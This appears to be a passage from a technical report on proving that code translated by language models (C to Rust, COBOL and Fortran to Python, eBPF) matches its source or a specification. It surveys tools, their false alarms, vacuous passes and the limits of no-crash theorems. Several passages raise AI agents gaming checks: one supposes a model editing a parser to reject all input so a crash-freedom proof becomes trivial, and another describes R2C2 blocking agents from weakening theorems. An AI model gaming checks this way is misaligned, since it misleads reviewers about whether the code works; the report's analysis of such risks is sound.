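False alarms were much more common when Kim and colleagues ran both tools on their 519 newer translations. VERT accepted 158, reported a counterexample for 132 and gave no result for 229. RustAssure accepted 147, reported a difference for 74 and gave no result for 298. Of VERT's counterexamples, 120 were false alarms about translations that the researchers had proved correct. In 65 of these, VERT had generated an impossible input, such as an array paired with the wrong length. In 32, it had checked for identical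 behaviour where refinement was enough, for example where the C was undefined and the Rust panicked. In the other 23, its preprocessing had changed the program before the comparison. RustAssure reported differences for 68 of the proved translations. It sometimes paired the wrong arguments, and after a timeout it compared unfinished graphs.

Neither tool produced a valid counterexample for the three translations that were actually wrong. The tools also never reached extreme values such as the largest 32-bit integer, because VERT's bounded check covered only small values and RustAssure held some inputs constant. A rejection from either tool therefore needs further checking. An acceptance does too, because later re-testing found defects in the output of both tools.

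### Programs that have to finish

A check's loop limit matters less if the program's own loops are limited. Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network packets or record which files a process opens. These programs use an instruction format called eBPF. Before one can run, the kernel's verifier checks that it accesses only permitted memory and will finish. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate eBPF programs from C to Rust, and accepts a translation only if a solver shows it is equivalent to the original.

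eBPF programs must finish within a limit, so symbolic execution can often follow every path to its end. The C and Rust versions also compile to the same instruction format, so Heimdall can compare the compiled programs without converting between C and Rust data types. In Heimdall's model, a program has only three kinds of output to compare: its return value, the events it emits and the final contents of tables called *maps*.

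The kernel would almost certainly not load `sum` as written, because its loop can run four billion times. It could load a version that rejects any n above 1,000. The schoolbook formula with the same limit would be a correct translation of that version, and a check covering 1,000 iterations would prove it.

Heimdall uses a formula to have the solver Z3 search for an input, and a key in a map, for which the two programs produce different outputs. Maps need care because the program may compute the keys as it runs. Suppose it stores 1 under key a and then 2 under key b. Heimdall encodes the value under any key k as "2 if k = b, otherwise 1 if k = a, otherwise the original value". This is right even when a and b are the same key, because the expression checks the later write first.

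A counterexample may mean that the original C is wrong, so a language model decides whether to repair the Rust or report a bug in the C. This process uncovered nine bugs in published eBPF programs, and the developers have fixed eight. For example, `biostacks` used `sizeof(&data)`, which gives the size of an address, instead of `sizeof(data)`, so it cut 16-byte command names to eight bytes. Two other programs leaked kernel addresses that Linux randomises to make attacks harder.

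Heimdall's result is *conditional* equivalence, which assumes that every call to a kernel function succeeds and that memory the program never set contains zeros. Without these assumptions, Rust code that handled an error properly would count as different from C code that ignored it. But the assumptions also let a translation that handles errors badly pass. Kernel calls fail in practice, and Dasu and colleagues counted 137 places in their C programs where the code never checked for failure.

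With Claude Opus 4.6 working as an agent, Heimdall verified 109 of 115 programs, at an average cost of $3.04 each. Three more passed for only some of their entry points, and the other three were too large for the checker to produce a result. The researchers then ran ten of the verified programs alongside the C versions, 100 times each, and the recorded events matched every time.

Four agents also translated 51 of the programs without Heimdall's checks. Every translation compiled, and the kernel accepted between 36 and 49 from each agent, but only 6 to 11 were equivalent to the C. With the checks and their feedback, the same agents each produced between 36 and 50 equivalent translations. The count of 6 to 11 slightly understates how well the unaided agents did, because the checker also rejects translations that keep a value in a map where the C used a global variable, and that difference may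 not change what the program computes.

### When the formula differs from the program

A solver checks formulas, and someone has to make sure that those formulas describe the real programs. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) shows how much can go wrong at this step. Its translator uses fixed rules to turn COBOL, a business language that many banks still use, into Python, and the solver Z3 compares the output with the COBOL. Blain also applied this check to translations by a language model.

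In one of the paper's examples, a tax calculation applies a 24% rate to incomes up to and including $191,950. A hand-written faulty Python translation uses `<` where the COBOL has `<=`. It passes tests at $30,000, $75,000 and $150,000, but Z3 finds a counterexample at exactly $191,950, where the COBOL computes a tax of $46,068 and the Python computes $61,424.

Blain had Claude Opus 4.7 translate, without feedback, the 586 programs that IRONPROOF could prove in April 2026. Independent programmers had written 94 of them. Z3 proved 40 of those 94 translations correct, found counterexamples for 30 (32%) and could not settle 24. For the programs that Blain had written or generated, Z3 proved 98% of the translations correct. The model correctly translated all 440 generated programs, which consist of simple arithmetic and conditions, so a benchmark of only such programs would have shown no errors.

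The 32% is less certain than a count of counterexamples usually is, because some of the counterexamples may come from how IRONPROOF models the COBOL and not from the language model's mistakes. Across the whole set, Z3 refuted 38 of the language model's translations, and 21 of these had wrong starting values or counts. Blain associates such errors with programs that count file records, and IRONPROOF doesn't model file operations.

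The proofs have the same weakness. In August 2026, Blain ran the COBOL and Python versions of 49 independently written programs that IRONPROOF had proved, using the GnuCOBOL compiler for the COBOL. In 24 of them, the results differed on a variable that the proof covered. The main cause was that COBOL cuts a number down to fit the field that stores it, so 105 becomes 05 in a two-digit field. IRONPROOF's formulas use numbers of unlimited size and precision, the same simplification that would hide the bug in `sum`.

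For 13 of the 49 programs, the formula for the Python code agreed with GnuCOBOL, but the Python program itself did not, because its main routine called an empty function. The solver had compared the function bodies without following the program's execution from the start. Blain has since changed IRONPROOF but has not repeated the test.

The translator and the checker also share a parser. If it misreads a COBOL statement, both formulas contain the same mistake and the proof succeeds. The check can catch errors in generating the Python, but not in reading the COBOL. VERT has a similar problem if the WebAssembly compiler or rWasm makes a mistake, although its oracle doesn't come from the model that wrote the translation.

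### Passing without checking anything

A solver may find no input on which two programs give different results because the programs agree on every input, or because there were no inputs to compare. A check that reports success without comparing or testing anything relevant has passed *vacuously*.

Two reasonable-looking settings can cause this. Suppose a tester wants to skip the trivial cases of `sum` and tells the checker to assume that n is greater than 100. The checker makes 100 copies of the loop, with unwinding checks off. The assumption excludes every n up to 100 and the loop limit excludes the rest, so the check would accept a Rust function that always returned 7.

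A proof can also cover something real but much less than it appears to. Blain examined this for the 606 programs that the current version of IRONPROOF proves equivalent:

| What the proof covers | Programs |
|---|---|
| A program with no input, so only one possible execution | 540 |
| One execution of a program that does read input | 37 |
| Many inputs, but none that affects a proved result | 15 |
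| Many inputs, at least one of which affects a proved result | 14 |

For the 540 programs without input, the proof is complete, but running each version once would have given much the same assurance. The last 14 programs are the only ones for which the solver did what tests could not. IRONPROOF's headline proof rate, 606 of the 782 programs it attempted to check, does not show how few of the proofs went beyond testing.

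A tester can detect a vacuous pass by asking the solver for any input that satisfies the assumptions and the loop limit, without requiring that the results differ. In the `sum` example no such input exists, so the pass is vacuous. This test would miss a check that has valid inputs but compares the wrong outputs, or compares a result that no input affects. For those cases, a tester can check which inputs each compared result depends on, as Blain did.

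Another way is to plant a bug and see whether the check rejects it. Adding 1 to the Rust result should make any working check of `sum` fail. *Mutation testing* repeats this with many planted bugs and measures what share the check catches. The bugs need to vary, because catching one that affects every input shows only that the check compares something. A bug that appears only when n exceeds 1,000 would pass a check with 100 loop copies, revealing the check's limit.

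Rejections during ordinary use are weaker evidence of the same kind. IRONPROOF refuted six of its own translations in August, as well as the 38 by the language model, so its check can reject translations. It currently refutes none of its own, which would not be enough to show this. Heimdall likewise rejected at least 40 of the 51 translations from each unaided agent. These counts don't measure the share of wrong translations that get through, because that requires knowing in advance which translations are wrong.

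## Can a translation be proved correct for every input?

A bounded check copies a loop's body a fixed number of times, so a proof about every input has to handle loops differently. It usually relies on a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first iteration and stays true after each one. With an invariant, a prover can establish what is true when the loop ends without knowing how many times it ran. Language models can now write both the invariants and the proofs that use them. Kim and colleagues reported 486 proofs for C-to-Rust translations, written by AI agents, that hold for any number of loop iterations, though the programs averaged only 13 lines.

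### Lifting code into a small language

*Verified lifting* translates ordinary code into a small specialised language and proves that the two versions are equivalent. The target might be Spark, which spreads calculations on large datasets over many computers, or TACO, which generates fast code for arrays of numbers. Older lifting tools searched through possible translations, and some needed over 1,000 lines of hand-written guidance for each target language. *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs* (Bhatia, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the search with GPT-4. Its system, LLMLift, defines the target language's operations as short Python functions, because models are far better at Python than at the target languages.

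One example is a Java function that adds up the numbers in a list, skipping any that are 100 or more. GPT-4's translation replaces each skipped number with 0 and adds up the whole list. In a separate request, GPT-4 wrote the invariant: after the Java loop has processed i numbers, its running total equals the translation's result for the first i numbers, and i is between 0 and the length of the list.

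An SMT solver then checks three conditions. First, the invariant must hold before the loop starts, which it does because the total is 0 and the translation returns 0 for an empty list. Second, each iteration must preserve the invariant, which it does because both results change by the same amount, either the next number or 0. Third, when the loop stops, the invariant must imply that the Java total equals the translation's result for the whole list, which it does because i then equals the length of the list.

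*Quokka* (2025), which evaluates nine models at writing invariants, points out that an invariant can be true but too weak to complete a proof. If GPT-4 had written only that i lies between 0 and the length of the list, the first two conditions would hold but the third would fail, because the invariant wouldn't relate the two totals. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the translation is wrong. LLMLift allows up to 50 requests for a translation, and up to 10 requests for invariants for each translation.

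LLMLift translated and proved 44 of 45 Spark programs, compared with 40 for an older search tool, and all 60 TACO programs, compared with 57 for another. A later system, STAGG, uses a model's suggestions to guide a search. *Guided Tensor Lifting* (2025) reports that STAGG lifted 99% of its benchmarks in an average of 3.19 seconds.

These results were possible largely because the task is restricted. LLMLift's source programs are functions without side effects, and its invariants typically have the same form as the one above, a range for i plus an expression in the target language. Invariants for translation into Rust have no such template, because a model can restructure the code in almost any way.

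### Where the proof of `sum` fails

The attempted proof for the unsigned `sum` in the first section used a loop invariant to show that the C function returns n(n − 1)/2 modulo 2³². The proof fails only at the final comparison with the Rust, because the 32-bit multiplication loses the high bits of a large product. A stronger invariant would not help, because the two functions return different results for some large n.

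Multiplying in 64 bits repairs the translation:

```rust
fn sum(n: u32) -> u32 {
    let m = n as u64;
    (m * m.wrapping_sub(1) / 2) as u32
}
```

The largest product, (2³² − 1)(2³² − 2), fits in 64 bits, so the multiplication cannot overflow. For n = 0 the subtraction wraps around, but the product is still 0. Converting back to `u32` keeps the lowest 32 bits, which is the same as taking the result modulo 2³². The Rust function therefore returns the value that the invariant gives for the C function, and the proof covers all 4,294,967,296 inputs.

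Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, automated proofs of this kind, which compare a loop with a formula. Their system, Trivet, checks LLVM's optimisations, not translations between languages. In one example, the loop divides by repeated subtraction. It starts with x = ⌊n/a⌋, subtracts b until x is less than b, and returns the number of subtractions, q. The optimised version divides n by ab in one step.

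An agent running GPT-5.5 supplied the invariant q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(ab)⌋, whose left side adds the subtractions done to those remaining. The agent also used the invariant to prove that the counter never overflows, and the proof assistant Lean checked the whole argument. Trivet proved all 14 of the correct loop replacements in the evaluation and refuted 13 of the 14 incorrect ones.

Trivet was also useful for code without loops. Alive2, a solver-based checker for LLVM, ran for two hours without proving that (x/y) × y ≤ x for unsigned 32-bit numbers. Trivet proved it in under six minutes.

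### When both programs have loops

A translation usually has its own loops, so the invariant has to relate the variables of both programs at matching points. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) shows how a model can get this relation wrong. Its example is a program that calculates one row of a picture of the Mandelbrot set, and an optimised version of that program. Both calculate each pixel using variables x and y, which start at 0. The original resets them at the end of each pixel, while the optimised version resets them at the start of the next one.

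Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but its explanation included the false claim that x and y have the same values in both programs every time the two outer loops return to their starting point. In one run that the researchers worked through, x is 0 in the original and 5 in the optimised version after the first pixel.

A correct invariant needs three cases. Before the first pixel, x and y are 0 in both programs. Between pixels, they are 0 in the original but may have other values in the optimised version. After the last pixel, neither program resets them, so their values match. Opus found this invariant itself when it had to write a machine-checkable proof.

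In one study, five models tried to prove the equivalence of 200 pairs of programs in two small invented languages. The checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs written without feedback, and 80% when the models could respond to its error messages. With this feedback, the two strongest models each reached 97%. The programs in every pair were equivalent, so each rejection meant that a model had failed to prove something true.

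Some of the accepted proofs relied mostly on a solver. On the 146 pairs that both models proved, the solver handled steps covering 7% of the program statements in GPT-6.1 Sol's proofs and 77% in GPT-6 Luna's.

### How R2C2 proves a translation from C to Rust

Real languages add two difficulties. C and Rust store the same data differently, and their existing formal definitions don't describe behaviour in the same terms. Kim and colleagues' system, R2C2, avoids the second difficulty by compiling both programs to LLVM's intermediate language and comparing the results. It switches off loop unrolling and other optimisations that could make the two versions differ unnecessarily. The proofs rely on a formal definition of the intermediate language in the proof assistant Rocq.

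The main example is `has_duplicate`, a function that returns true if a list of integers contains the same number twice. Both versions copy the list, sort the copy and look for two equal neighbours. The C version uses a temporary array and compares each `s[i]` with `s[i - 1]`. The Rust version uses a `Vec`, Rust's growable array, and calls `s.windows(2).any(|w| w[0] == w[1])`. In memory, the C array is a row of integers, while the `Vec` is a small record containing a capacity, a length and the address where the integers are stored.

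R2C2 first wraps each function in a small program called a driver. The driver receives the input in a neutral form, such as the list [3, 1, 3], and lays it out in memory the way the C or Rust function expects. It then calls the function and converts the results back to the neutral form. A *trace* lists the program's exchanges with the outside world, in order, followed by the final result. In this example, the trace contains the input [3, 1, 3], the answer true, and the list again, unchanged by the function.

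The sets of behaviours from the first section, Beh(S) and Beh(T), are now sets of traces. The translation is correct if every trace of the Rust program is also a trace of the C program. Each trace includes the input, so this condition covers all inputs. If the C program has undefined behaviour, the Rust program may still do anything. So if the list is so long that the C program's temporary array doesn't fit on the stack, the proof doesn't have to cover what the Rust program does.

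R2C2 compares data with different layouts by using a *common abstraction*, a kind of value that both layouts can represent. The C array and the Rust `Vec` both represent a list, so the proof can use the statement that both currently hold the list v, without comparing bytes. R2C2 has common abstractions for lists, strings, records, two-dimensional tables and files.

It describes library functions in the same way. C's `sort` takes the addresses where the array begins and ends, while Rust's takes an address and a length. It describes both as leaving the same numbers in memory in sorted order. If both programs sort the same list, they therefore end up with the same result, and the proof does not need to cover how the sorting algorithms work.

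The complete proof is a chain of four refinements:

1. The Rust program refines a version of itself with the code of its library functions copied in.
2. That version refines the C program, which also has its library code copied in, along with extra conditions stating what each library call requires and guarantees.
3. That C program refines the same program with its library functions separate again.
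4. That program refines the original C program, without the extra conditions.

If refinement holds at each link, it holds across the whole chain, because a subset of a subset is still a subset. Only the second link depends on the particular translation. Kim and colleagues proved the other three once, for all programs.

The second link is a *simulation* proof, which follows both programs side by side on an unknown input and shows that their states stay related. Both versions of `has_duplicate` start with the same list v. The temporary array and the `Vec` both hold v after the copy and the sorted list w after the sort.

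The proof then needs an invariant that relates the two loops. Whenever the C loop is at index i, the Rust loop is at the pair that starts at i − 1, and 1 ≤ i < n, where n is the length. In each iteration, both programs compare w[i − 1] with w[i]. If the numbers are equal, or if this was the last pair, both loops stop with the same answer. Otherwise, both advance by one and the invariant holds again.

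For the list [3, 1, 3], w is [1, 3, 3]. Both programs compare 1 with 3, then 3 with 3, and return true. The argument doesn't depend on these numbers or on the length of the list, so it covers every list without unrolling the loop. The same method works for loops that never finish, because it only requires that each pair of matching steps leads to another.

AI agents do the parts that vary between translations. One agent matches the arguments of the two functions, for example pairing C's address and length with Rust's single list argument. Another writes the proof of the second link, and Rocq checks every step. R2C2 also checks that the proof has no gaps or added axioms, and the agent cannot weaken the theorem, so a faulty proof doesn't get a translation accepted. If the agent concludes that a translation is wrong, it proposes an input on which the programs should differ. R2C2 runs both programs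 on that input and discards the input if the compiled C program is undefined there.

### What R2C2 proved

Kim and colleagues tested R2C2 on the 519 C programs in VERT's benchmark, the longest of which has 154 lines. GPT-6 Sol translated them into Rust, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the proofs.

| Outcome | Programs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 486 | |
| Real counterexample | 3 | A very long string (1), running out of memory (2) |
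| False counterexample | 23 | Signed overflow (20) or access past the end of a table row (3), undefined in C but not in the compiled code |
| No result | 7 | Unsupported features: recursive data structures (4), an optional string as the result (1), closures (1), an LLVM attribute (1) |

The very long string has more than four billion characters. The C program stores the length in a 32-bit integer, so it treats a string of 2³² + 3 characters as having only 3 and processes just those. The Rust program makes room for 3 characters but then goes through the whole string and panics. In the other two cases, C's `calloc` returns a null pointer when memory runs out, while Rust's `vec!` stops the program. Kim and colleagues note that this difference may be acceptable. Current models evidently make few mistakes on functions this short, so here R2C2 mainly confirmed correct translations.

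In one of the false counterexamples, the C program creates a table with `sum + 1` columns. If `sum` is the largest possible integer, the addition overflows. Clang's output wraps around in that case, and R2C2 requires the Rust to match it. The signed `sum` would probably fail the same way at n = 65,537.

These 23 translations also remain unproved for all other inputs. Excluding the inputs that cause overflow might allow a proof, but users can currently choose only from a fixed list of restrictions, such as requiring an integer to be positive. Kim and colleagues expect that allowing arbitrary restrictions would not be hard.

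The 512 programs with a result took an average of 23.3 minutes and $2.91 each, or about $1,500 in total. Half took 13 minutes or less. The most expensive, with three nested loops, took over five and a half hours and cost $44.31. A stronger model doesn't necessarily save money. On seven hard programs, Claude Opus 5.5 was faster than GPT-6.1 Sol (an average of 137 minutes versus 193) but cost more ($60.78 versus $27.29).

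Kim and colleagues also tried R2C2 on a real library, the 312-line reference implementation of the image format QOI. It took 12.6 hours to prove the function that reads an image file and 7.0 hours to prove the one that writes it. The library is about 23 times as long as the average benchmark program, and the two proofs together took about 50 times as long as the average benchmark proof. One library is not enough to establish how proof time grows with program length, but at this rate a project of 100,000 lines would take far too long to be practical without splitting it up.

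### What the theorem covers

An accepted proof means that, for every permitted input, anything the compiled Rust function does is something the compiled C function could do. If both compilers are correct, the final Rust binary also refines the original C source. The proof holds for any number of loop iterations and for inputs as large as the computer's address range allows. Kim and colleagues chose the permitted inputs for each benchmark program by hand.

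R2C2 handles programs with a single public function (one that other code can call). For a library with several, the R2C2 paper suggests proving each pair of functions separately, as it does for QOI. Each driver makes one call, starting from fresh memory, so separate proofs would not cover data that a library keeps between calls.

The program may call any of 25 C library functions and 49 Rust ones, and the proof assumes that R2C2's descriptions of them are correct. It may also use other library functions if the compiler copies their code into the program. Someone has to write a description of any other library function before the program can use it.

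Support for input and output is limited to a few functions. In QOI, the trace records opening, reading and closing a file, and both programs must perform the same operations in the same order. If the C program reads a file in several calls and the Rust program reads it all at once, the proof fails even though both get the same data. R2C2 also leaves out the buffering that C adds to file operations.

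The theorem does not cover programs with several threads. The library functions that Kim and colleagues describe deal with memory, text, arithmetic and files, not threads or locks. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* page describes a planned tool, CLEAR, that would check concurrent C programs against their Rust translations, also at the level of LLVM's intermediate language. The page gives no results yet.

### Proving the rules instead of the program

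Another approach is to have a language model write general translation rules and prove them correct, then let an ordinary program apply them. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to translate 105,631 lines of scientific software from Fortran into Python. Fortran's `ANINT` function, for example, rounds 2.5 to 3, while the obvious Python equivalent, `np.round`, gives 2. In an experiment with 50 snippets that used `ANINT` or a related function, Claude Opus 5.5 mistranslated an average of 34.5. In ForTress, the model proved in Lean that the `np.round` rule is wrong, then wrote a corrected rule and proved it right. The corrected rule then applies wherever `ANINT` occurs.

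The researchers checked 188 claims about rules in this way and proved 121 of them, including 41 that hold only under additional conditions. They did not prove that the rules combine into correct programs. Instead, they tested the complete translations, and every output matched the Fortran output bit for bit.

The proof for `ANINT` also treats numbers as exact, whereas Python rounds them. Opus 5.5 sometimes translated `ANINT(x)` as `floor(x + 0.5)`, which is wrong for x just below 0.5 because Python rounds the sum up to 1. With exact numbers the sum stays below 1 and the formula is correct there, so a proof of this kind could not detect that particular error.

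The table compares what each system proves about model-written translations or the rules behind them. The success rates are not comparable because the programs differ so much.

| System | What it proves | Loops | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMLift (Bhatia and colleagues) | Functions without side effects, lifted into small languages | Any number of iterations | 137 of 138 |
| Heimdall (Dasu and colleagues) | Linux kernel extensions, C to Rust, if kernel calls succeed | Every path, because the kernel requires programs to finish | 109 of 115 |
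| IRONPROOF (Blain) | Arithmetic and conditions, COBOL to Python | Leaves results that depend on a loop unproved, with few exceptions | 40 of 94 independently written programs |
| ForTress (Dai and colleagues) | Individual rules, Fortran to Python | Tests whole programs only | 121 of 188 claims |
| R2C2 (Kim and colleagues) | Programs with one public function, C to Rust | Any number of iterations | 486 of 519 |

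## What is gained by proving code against a written specification?

Proving that a translation matches its source requires no description of what the program is for, but the translation inherits the source's bugs, such as the wrong totals that the unsigned C function `sum` returns from n = 92,683. A function proved against the specification "return the sum of the whole numbers below n" cannot keep that mistake:

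```rust
fn sum(n: u32) -> u64 {
    let m = n as u64;
    m * m.saturating_sub(1) / 2
}
```

This version returns 4,295,022,903 at n = 92,683 and is correct for every n. It is not equivalent to the C function. Any code that calls it has to accept a 64-bit number, so that code may need to change too.

The weakness of this approach is that the proof covers only the properties someone wrote into the specification. If the specification only requires that a function never crash, a function that always returns 0 meets it. Language models have recently proved that code meets both narrow specifications like this and much fuller ones, for programs far larger than the 13-line average in R2C2's benchmark.

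### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Many libraries already have most of a no-crash specification in the form of a fuzzing *harness*, a short program that takes arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously runs harnesses for open-source projects. Each run tests whether the library handles one input safely, and the theorem to prove is that it handles every input safely.

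Anthropic and its partner Theorem proved such theorems for 123 libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 harnesses. The proofs show that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code that must hold when the program reaches it). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover a noticeable share of them.

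According to a Russian trade report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an automatic step converted each fuzz test into a formal specification, and Claude then wrote a proof for the proof assistant Rocq to check. The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple instruction set, and total about 180 million lines. A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

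If a harness can reach a bug that crashes the library, the theorem is false and cannot be proved. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where the code needed a fix, the theorem is true only of the fixed version, so users of the old release have no guarantee.

Proving refinement could easily have left the overflow in libexpat undetected, because refinement allows the Rust to do anything where the C's behaviour is undefined. The no-crash theorem must hold in those cases too.

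Because the method works on binaries, nobody has to rewrite old code in a language designed for verification. OpenNET describes this as the method's main advantage. But each proof covers only one particular binary, so if a new compiler version produces different instructions, the proof has to change too. The theorems also don't cover threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware.

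Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, whose instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V's. The security company Zellic and its collaborator V12 have started formally verifying x86 binaries. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Zellic believes is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a Linux process running a complete x86 program of this kind from start to finish. The project also combines frontier models with human experts.

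### How much "no crash" leaves out

A no-crash proof, the kind that Anthropic and Theorem produced, reveals a wrong answer only if the error also causes a crash. The faulty 32-bit `sum` from the first section returns wrong numbers without crashing, so it would pass. If the Rust had used the ordinary operators, `n * (n - 1) / 2`, with overflow checks on, it would have panicked at n = 0 and at every n from 65,537 up, and the proof would have failed.

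Assertions can strengthen the theorem. A harness for `sum` could call the function twice and assert that f(n + 1) = f(n) + n, in wrapping 32-bit arithmetic, for every n below the largest 32-bit value. It could also assert that f(0) = 0. The table applies these requirements to three wrong functions, adding one requirement per row.

| Requirement | The faulty `sum` | Always returns 0 | The C function's answer plus 7 |
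|---|---|---|---|
| Never crashes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Also f(n + 1) = f(n) + n | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Also f(0) = 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Together, the three requirements allow only one function, because the value at 0 determines the value at 1, which determines the value at 2, and so on. They fully specify what `sum` returns without mentioning a loop or a formula. A no-crash theorem can be almost empty or quite demanding, depending on the assertions in the harness.

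A narrow theorem is also risky when the model proving it may edit the code. The model could change a parser to reject every file immediately, which would make it easy to prove free of crashes. Someone therefore has to review the fixes or run the library's ordinary tests on them. The repair loops in earlier sections had the same problem, but with a test suite instead of a theorem.

Proofs that go beyond crashes still leave out important properties. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) describes how AI agents proved that xv6, a small teaching operating system, does not crash and that a few programs running on it behave correctly, including `echo`, which prints the text it receives. The agents' work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The theorem does not cover *liveness*, the guarantee that something eventually happens, so a kernel that froze before `echo`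 printed anything would still satisfy the theorem. It also doesn't cover *non-interference*, so one process might be able to read another's data.

The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and its proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. That is about 183 lines of proof per machine instruction, more than five times the figure for Anthropic's typical binary. The kernel manages several processes sharing the same memory, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

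Narrow properties can also take a lot of work to prove. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents proved 22 memory-safety theorems about the C code that unpacks `.xz` files. They needed 1,595 sessions for the function `lzma_decode`.

### Specifications that already exist

Data formats are good candidates for full specifications because many have a public standard. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the standard for the zlib compressed format. Some of the standard's rules would not be covered by a proof that the code never crashes. For example, the first two bytes, read as a single number, must be a multiple of 31. (A common pair, 78 9C in hexadecimal, is 30,876, or 31 × 996.) The last four bytes must match a checksum of the unpacked data. A decompressor that skipped both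 checks might never crash, but it would accept damaged files.

The standard is written in English, however, and a proof needs a formal version. If whoever writes the formal version misreads a rule, the code can be proved correct against it and still violate the standard.

Python has no precise written definition. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does. CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code. As part of Anthropic's experiment, the model wrote a new interpreter in Rust for part of Python. The proof that this interpreter follows CPython's semantics uses Verus, a tool that checks Rust code against specifications written alongside it.

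Such a proof can only use somebody's formal account of what CPython does. To check the result against CPython itself, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of them. The remaining 0.05%, about 850 programs, involved edge cases the researchers already knew about. The tests can reveal errors in the formal account that the proof cannot, because the proof would still hold if the account described a slightly different language.

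### A theorem that is true but too weak

A more tempting shortcut is to prove a property that sounds like correctness and is much easier to state. A presentation by the developers of Lean features a version of zlib that an AI agent converted from C to Lean on its own. The converted library passed its test suite, and the agent proved this theorem about it, in simplified notation:

decompress(compress(data, level), limit) = data, if data is no larger than limit.

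The theorem covers all data up to the limit and every compression level. It rules out any bug that loses or changes data between compressing and decompressing it. But the theorem would still be true if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged. Such a library would compress nothing and could not read real zlib files.

The theorem also leaves three less obvious gaps. It covers only files that this library compressed, so the decompressor could fail on valid files from other programs. It doesn't require the decompressor to reject damaged files. It also applies only to data within the limit, so a decompressor that ignored the limit would still satisfy it. Such limits usually exist to stop a small malicious file from expanding until it fills the memory.

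This does not mean that the Lean library has these faults. Copying the data would fail any test that uses a real zlib file, so the test suite rules out the most obvious faults. A specification that ruled them out by proof would define which files are valid and what each one unpacks to, as RFC 1950 and its companion standard for the compressed data do. The theorem would then require `compress` to produce a valid file, and `decompress` to unpack every valid file correctly and reject all others. This statement would be much longer than one line, and a reader would need to know the format to check it.

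### Cryptographic code

A round-trip theorem would be an even worse specification for encryption, because a program that sends every message unencrypted satisfies decrypt(encrypt(message)) = message. Cryptographers have better specifications, since the standards define most algorithms as exact mathematical operations on bits and numbers.

Microsoft has rewritten SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, in Rust and is verifying the new code in Lean. It uses Aeneas, a tool that translates safe Rust into pure Lean functions, which return a result and change nothing else. For example, a Rust function might add 1 to a number stored in memory. The Lean version takes the old number and returns the new one, or an error if the addition overflows.

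The simplification works because Rust's ownership rules prevent any other part of the program from using the number while the function is changing it. In C, another pointer might refer to the same memory, and a proof would have to rule that out or keep track of it. Translating a C program into safe Rust can therefore make it easier to prove against a specification later, as well as removing memory errors. This benefit doesn't extend to unsafe blocks. For those, Google's team for the Rust library zerocopy is building Anneal, a tool designed for AI agents to use that lets developers write Lean specifications in the comments of unsafe code.

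SymCrypt's engineers write ordinary Rust, without a special subset for verification, and the proofs adapt when the engineers add versions optimised for particular processors. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," says Son Ho of the SymCrypt team. The presentation gives no figure for how much of this work language models do, so SymCrypt is better evidence for combining Rust and Lean than for using the models.

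Language models played a much clearer part in Google DeepMind's verification of code from Signal, the encrypted messaging app. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that a system called AlphaProof Code had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. Cryptographers can prove that the design of a messaging protocol is secure, but a mistake in the code can still expose messages, so the new proofs are about the compiled code.

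*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that human experts decided what to prove, and agents based on the model Gemini Carbon completed the proof in four weeks. DeepMind says such work used to take expert teams years. The proof is over three million lines of Lean according to Kohli and Chaudhuri's summary, but over six million according to Schock. DeepMind has released the verification files (Newzroom dot Africa, *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security*, 2026), so others can examine the theorems.

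EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes a harness program that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages in them. The theorems establish selected security guarantees for that program. They do not cover group conversations, the whole Signal app, or all of its library, libsignal.

DeepMind also tested the method by putting two bugs that Signal had already fixed back into a copy of the code. For each bug, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered code was insecure. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a failure to prove security, which might only mean that the agents stopped searching too early. It also shows that the specification is strong enough to exclude both bugs. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and writing a specification that excludes a known bug is easier than anticipating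 an unknown one.

Schock reports that people had to review only about 1% of the code base. If that refers to the Lean code, 1% is between 30,000 and 65,000 lines, depending on which total is right. That is a lot to read carefully, and a mistake in those lines could change what the theorems mean.

A separate public project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean, using Aeneas. Signal is running it with the Beneficial AI Foundation and the non-profit that develops Lean. The project's proofs would be about the Rust source, which engineers can read and maintain, not machine instructions.

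### Joining the two kinds of proof

A team can sometimes prove code against both a specification and another program. It first proves that a simple version of the program meets the specification, then proves that the real code agrees with the simple version.

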